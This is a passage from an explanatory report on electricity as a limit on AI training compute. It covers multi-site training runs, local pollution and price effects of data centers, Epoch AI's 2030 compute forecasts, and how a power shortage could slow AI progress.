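Splitting a training run across sites already works in part. Google has trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus for as long as they can get the power, since every extra site requires more permits and adds equipment that can fail. Splitting a run helps when the local grid can't supply enough power, but it doesn't reduce the total power or the number of chips needed.

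### Local objections

Data centers can harm people who live nearby in ways that hardly show in national figures. xAI's first Memphis cluster drew about 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand. The company installed gas turbines there, reportedly without pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, later spiked in nearby neighborhoods.

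The effect on electricity bills is less clear. States with many data centers, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. That may be changing, as wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some analysts instead blame the grid operator's forecasts, noting that Texas also has many new data centers but prices there rose much less.

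The IEA lists public opposition among the things now slowing projects, along with grid connections, turbines and memory chips. Developers could answer complaints about bills by paying for the new lines and plants. Complaints about pollution and noise are harder to settle with money, and a developer in a hurry has reason to choose places where people object less.

### Forecasts of training compute to 2030

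Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI compared power with the other limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). For each one, they estimated the largest training run it would allow in 2030:

| Limit | What could be available | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
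| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits the size of a training run because each batch has to pass through the model's layers one after another, and each training step has to finish before the next begins. Larger models need more steps and more time per step, so past a certain size a run can't finish within a few months, however many chips the developer adds.

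Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was the tightest limit they identified, followed closely by chips. Epoch AI later summarized the analysis as showing that training compute could keep growing 4× a year through 2030 and that the largest run would need over 5 GW of power.

Later figures roughly agree. If training compute grows 4× a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. In the 23-site example, 10 GW of 2025 chips yields 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If chip efficiency improves by 40 percent a year for nearly five years, chips will be about five times as efficient, and 8 GW would then be enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Construction and chip trends both point to a run of roughly that size by 2030, provided funding continues and one company devotes an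 entire site of about 8 GW to it. EPRI expects growth of 4× a year to end by the 2030s at the latest, unless the economy changes drastically.

### How much a slowdown would delay

How much a power shortage would slow AI depends on how slower compute growth affects progress in algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue that better algorithms come largely from experiments, which also need compute. Because compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that the horizon's growth should slow in proportion to compute growth. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they estimate delays of several years in reaching the longest horizons.

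The opposite assumption is that algorithms would keep improving at their old pace. The ability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index allow a rough comparison. Compute growth of 5× a year adds about 0.27 units a year, and better methods add about 0.30. Suppose run length stays fixed and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year:

| Power for the largest runs | Compute growth | Time for a year's progress if algorithms keep their pace | Time if algorithms slow with compute |
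|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.6× a year | 5× | 1 year | 1 year |
| Grows 1.5× a year | 2.1× | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Stops growing | 1.4× | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |

The truth is probably in between, because some ideas take little compute to try. Strict proportionality also fits 2026 poorly, since the time horizon has been doubling faster but the largest known training runs have not. A defender of proportionality could reply that companies' total compute, including what they use for experiments, kept growing quickly. Whitfill and colleagues also exclude the possibility that AI systems take over enough of the research to keep progress going without more chips.

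An electricity shortage might not affect the largest training runs at first. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. A company with the same split could triple its largest run without new power by cutting the rest of its research compute by a little over a fifth, but losing those experiments would slow the development of its later models.
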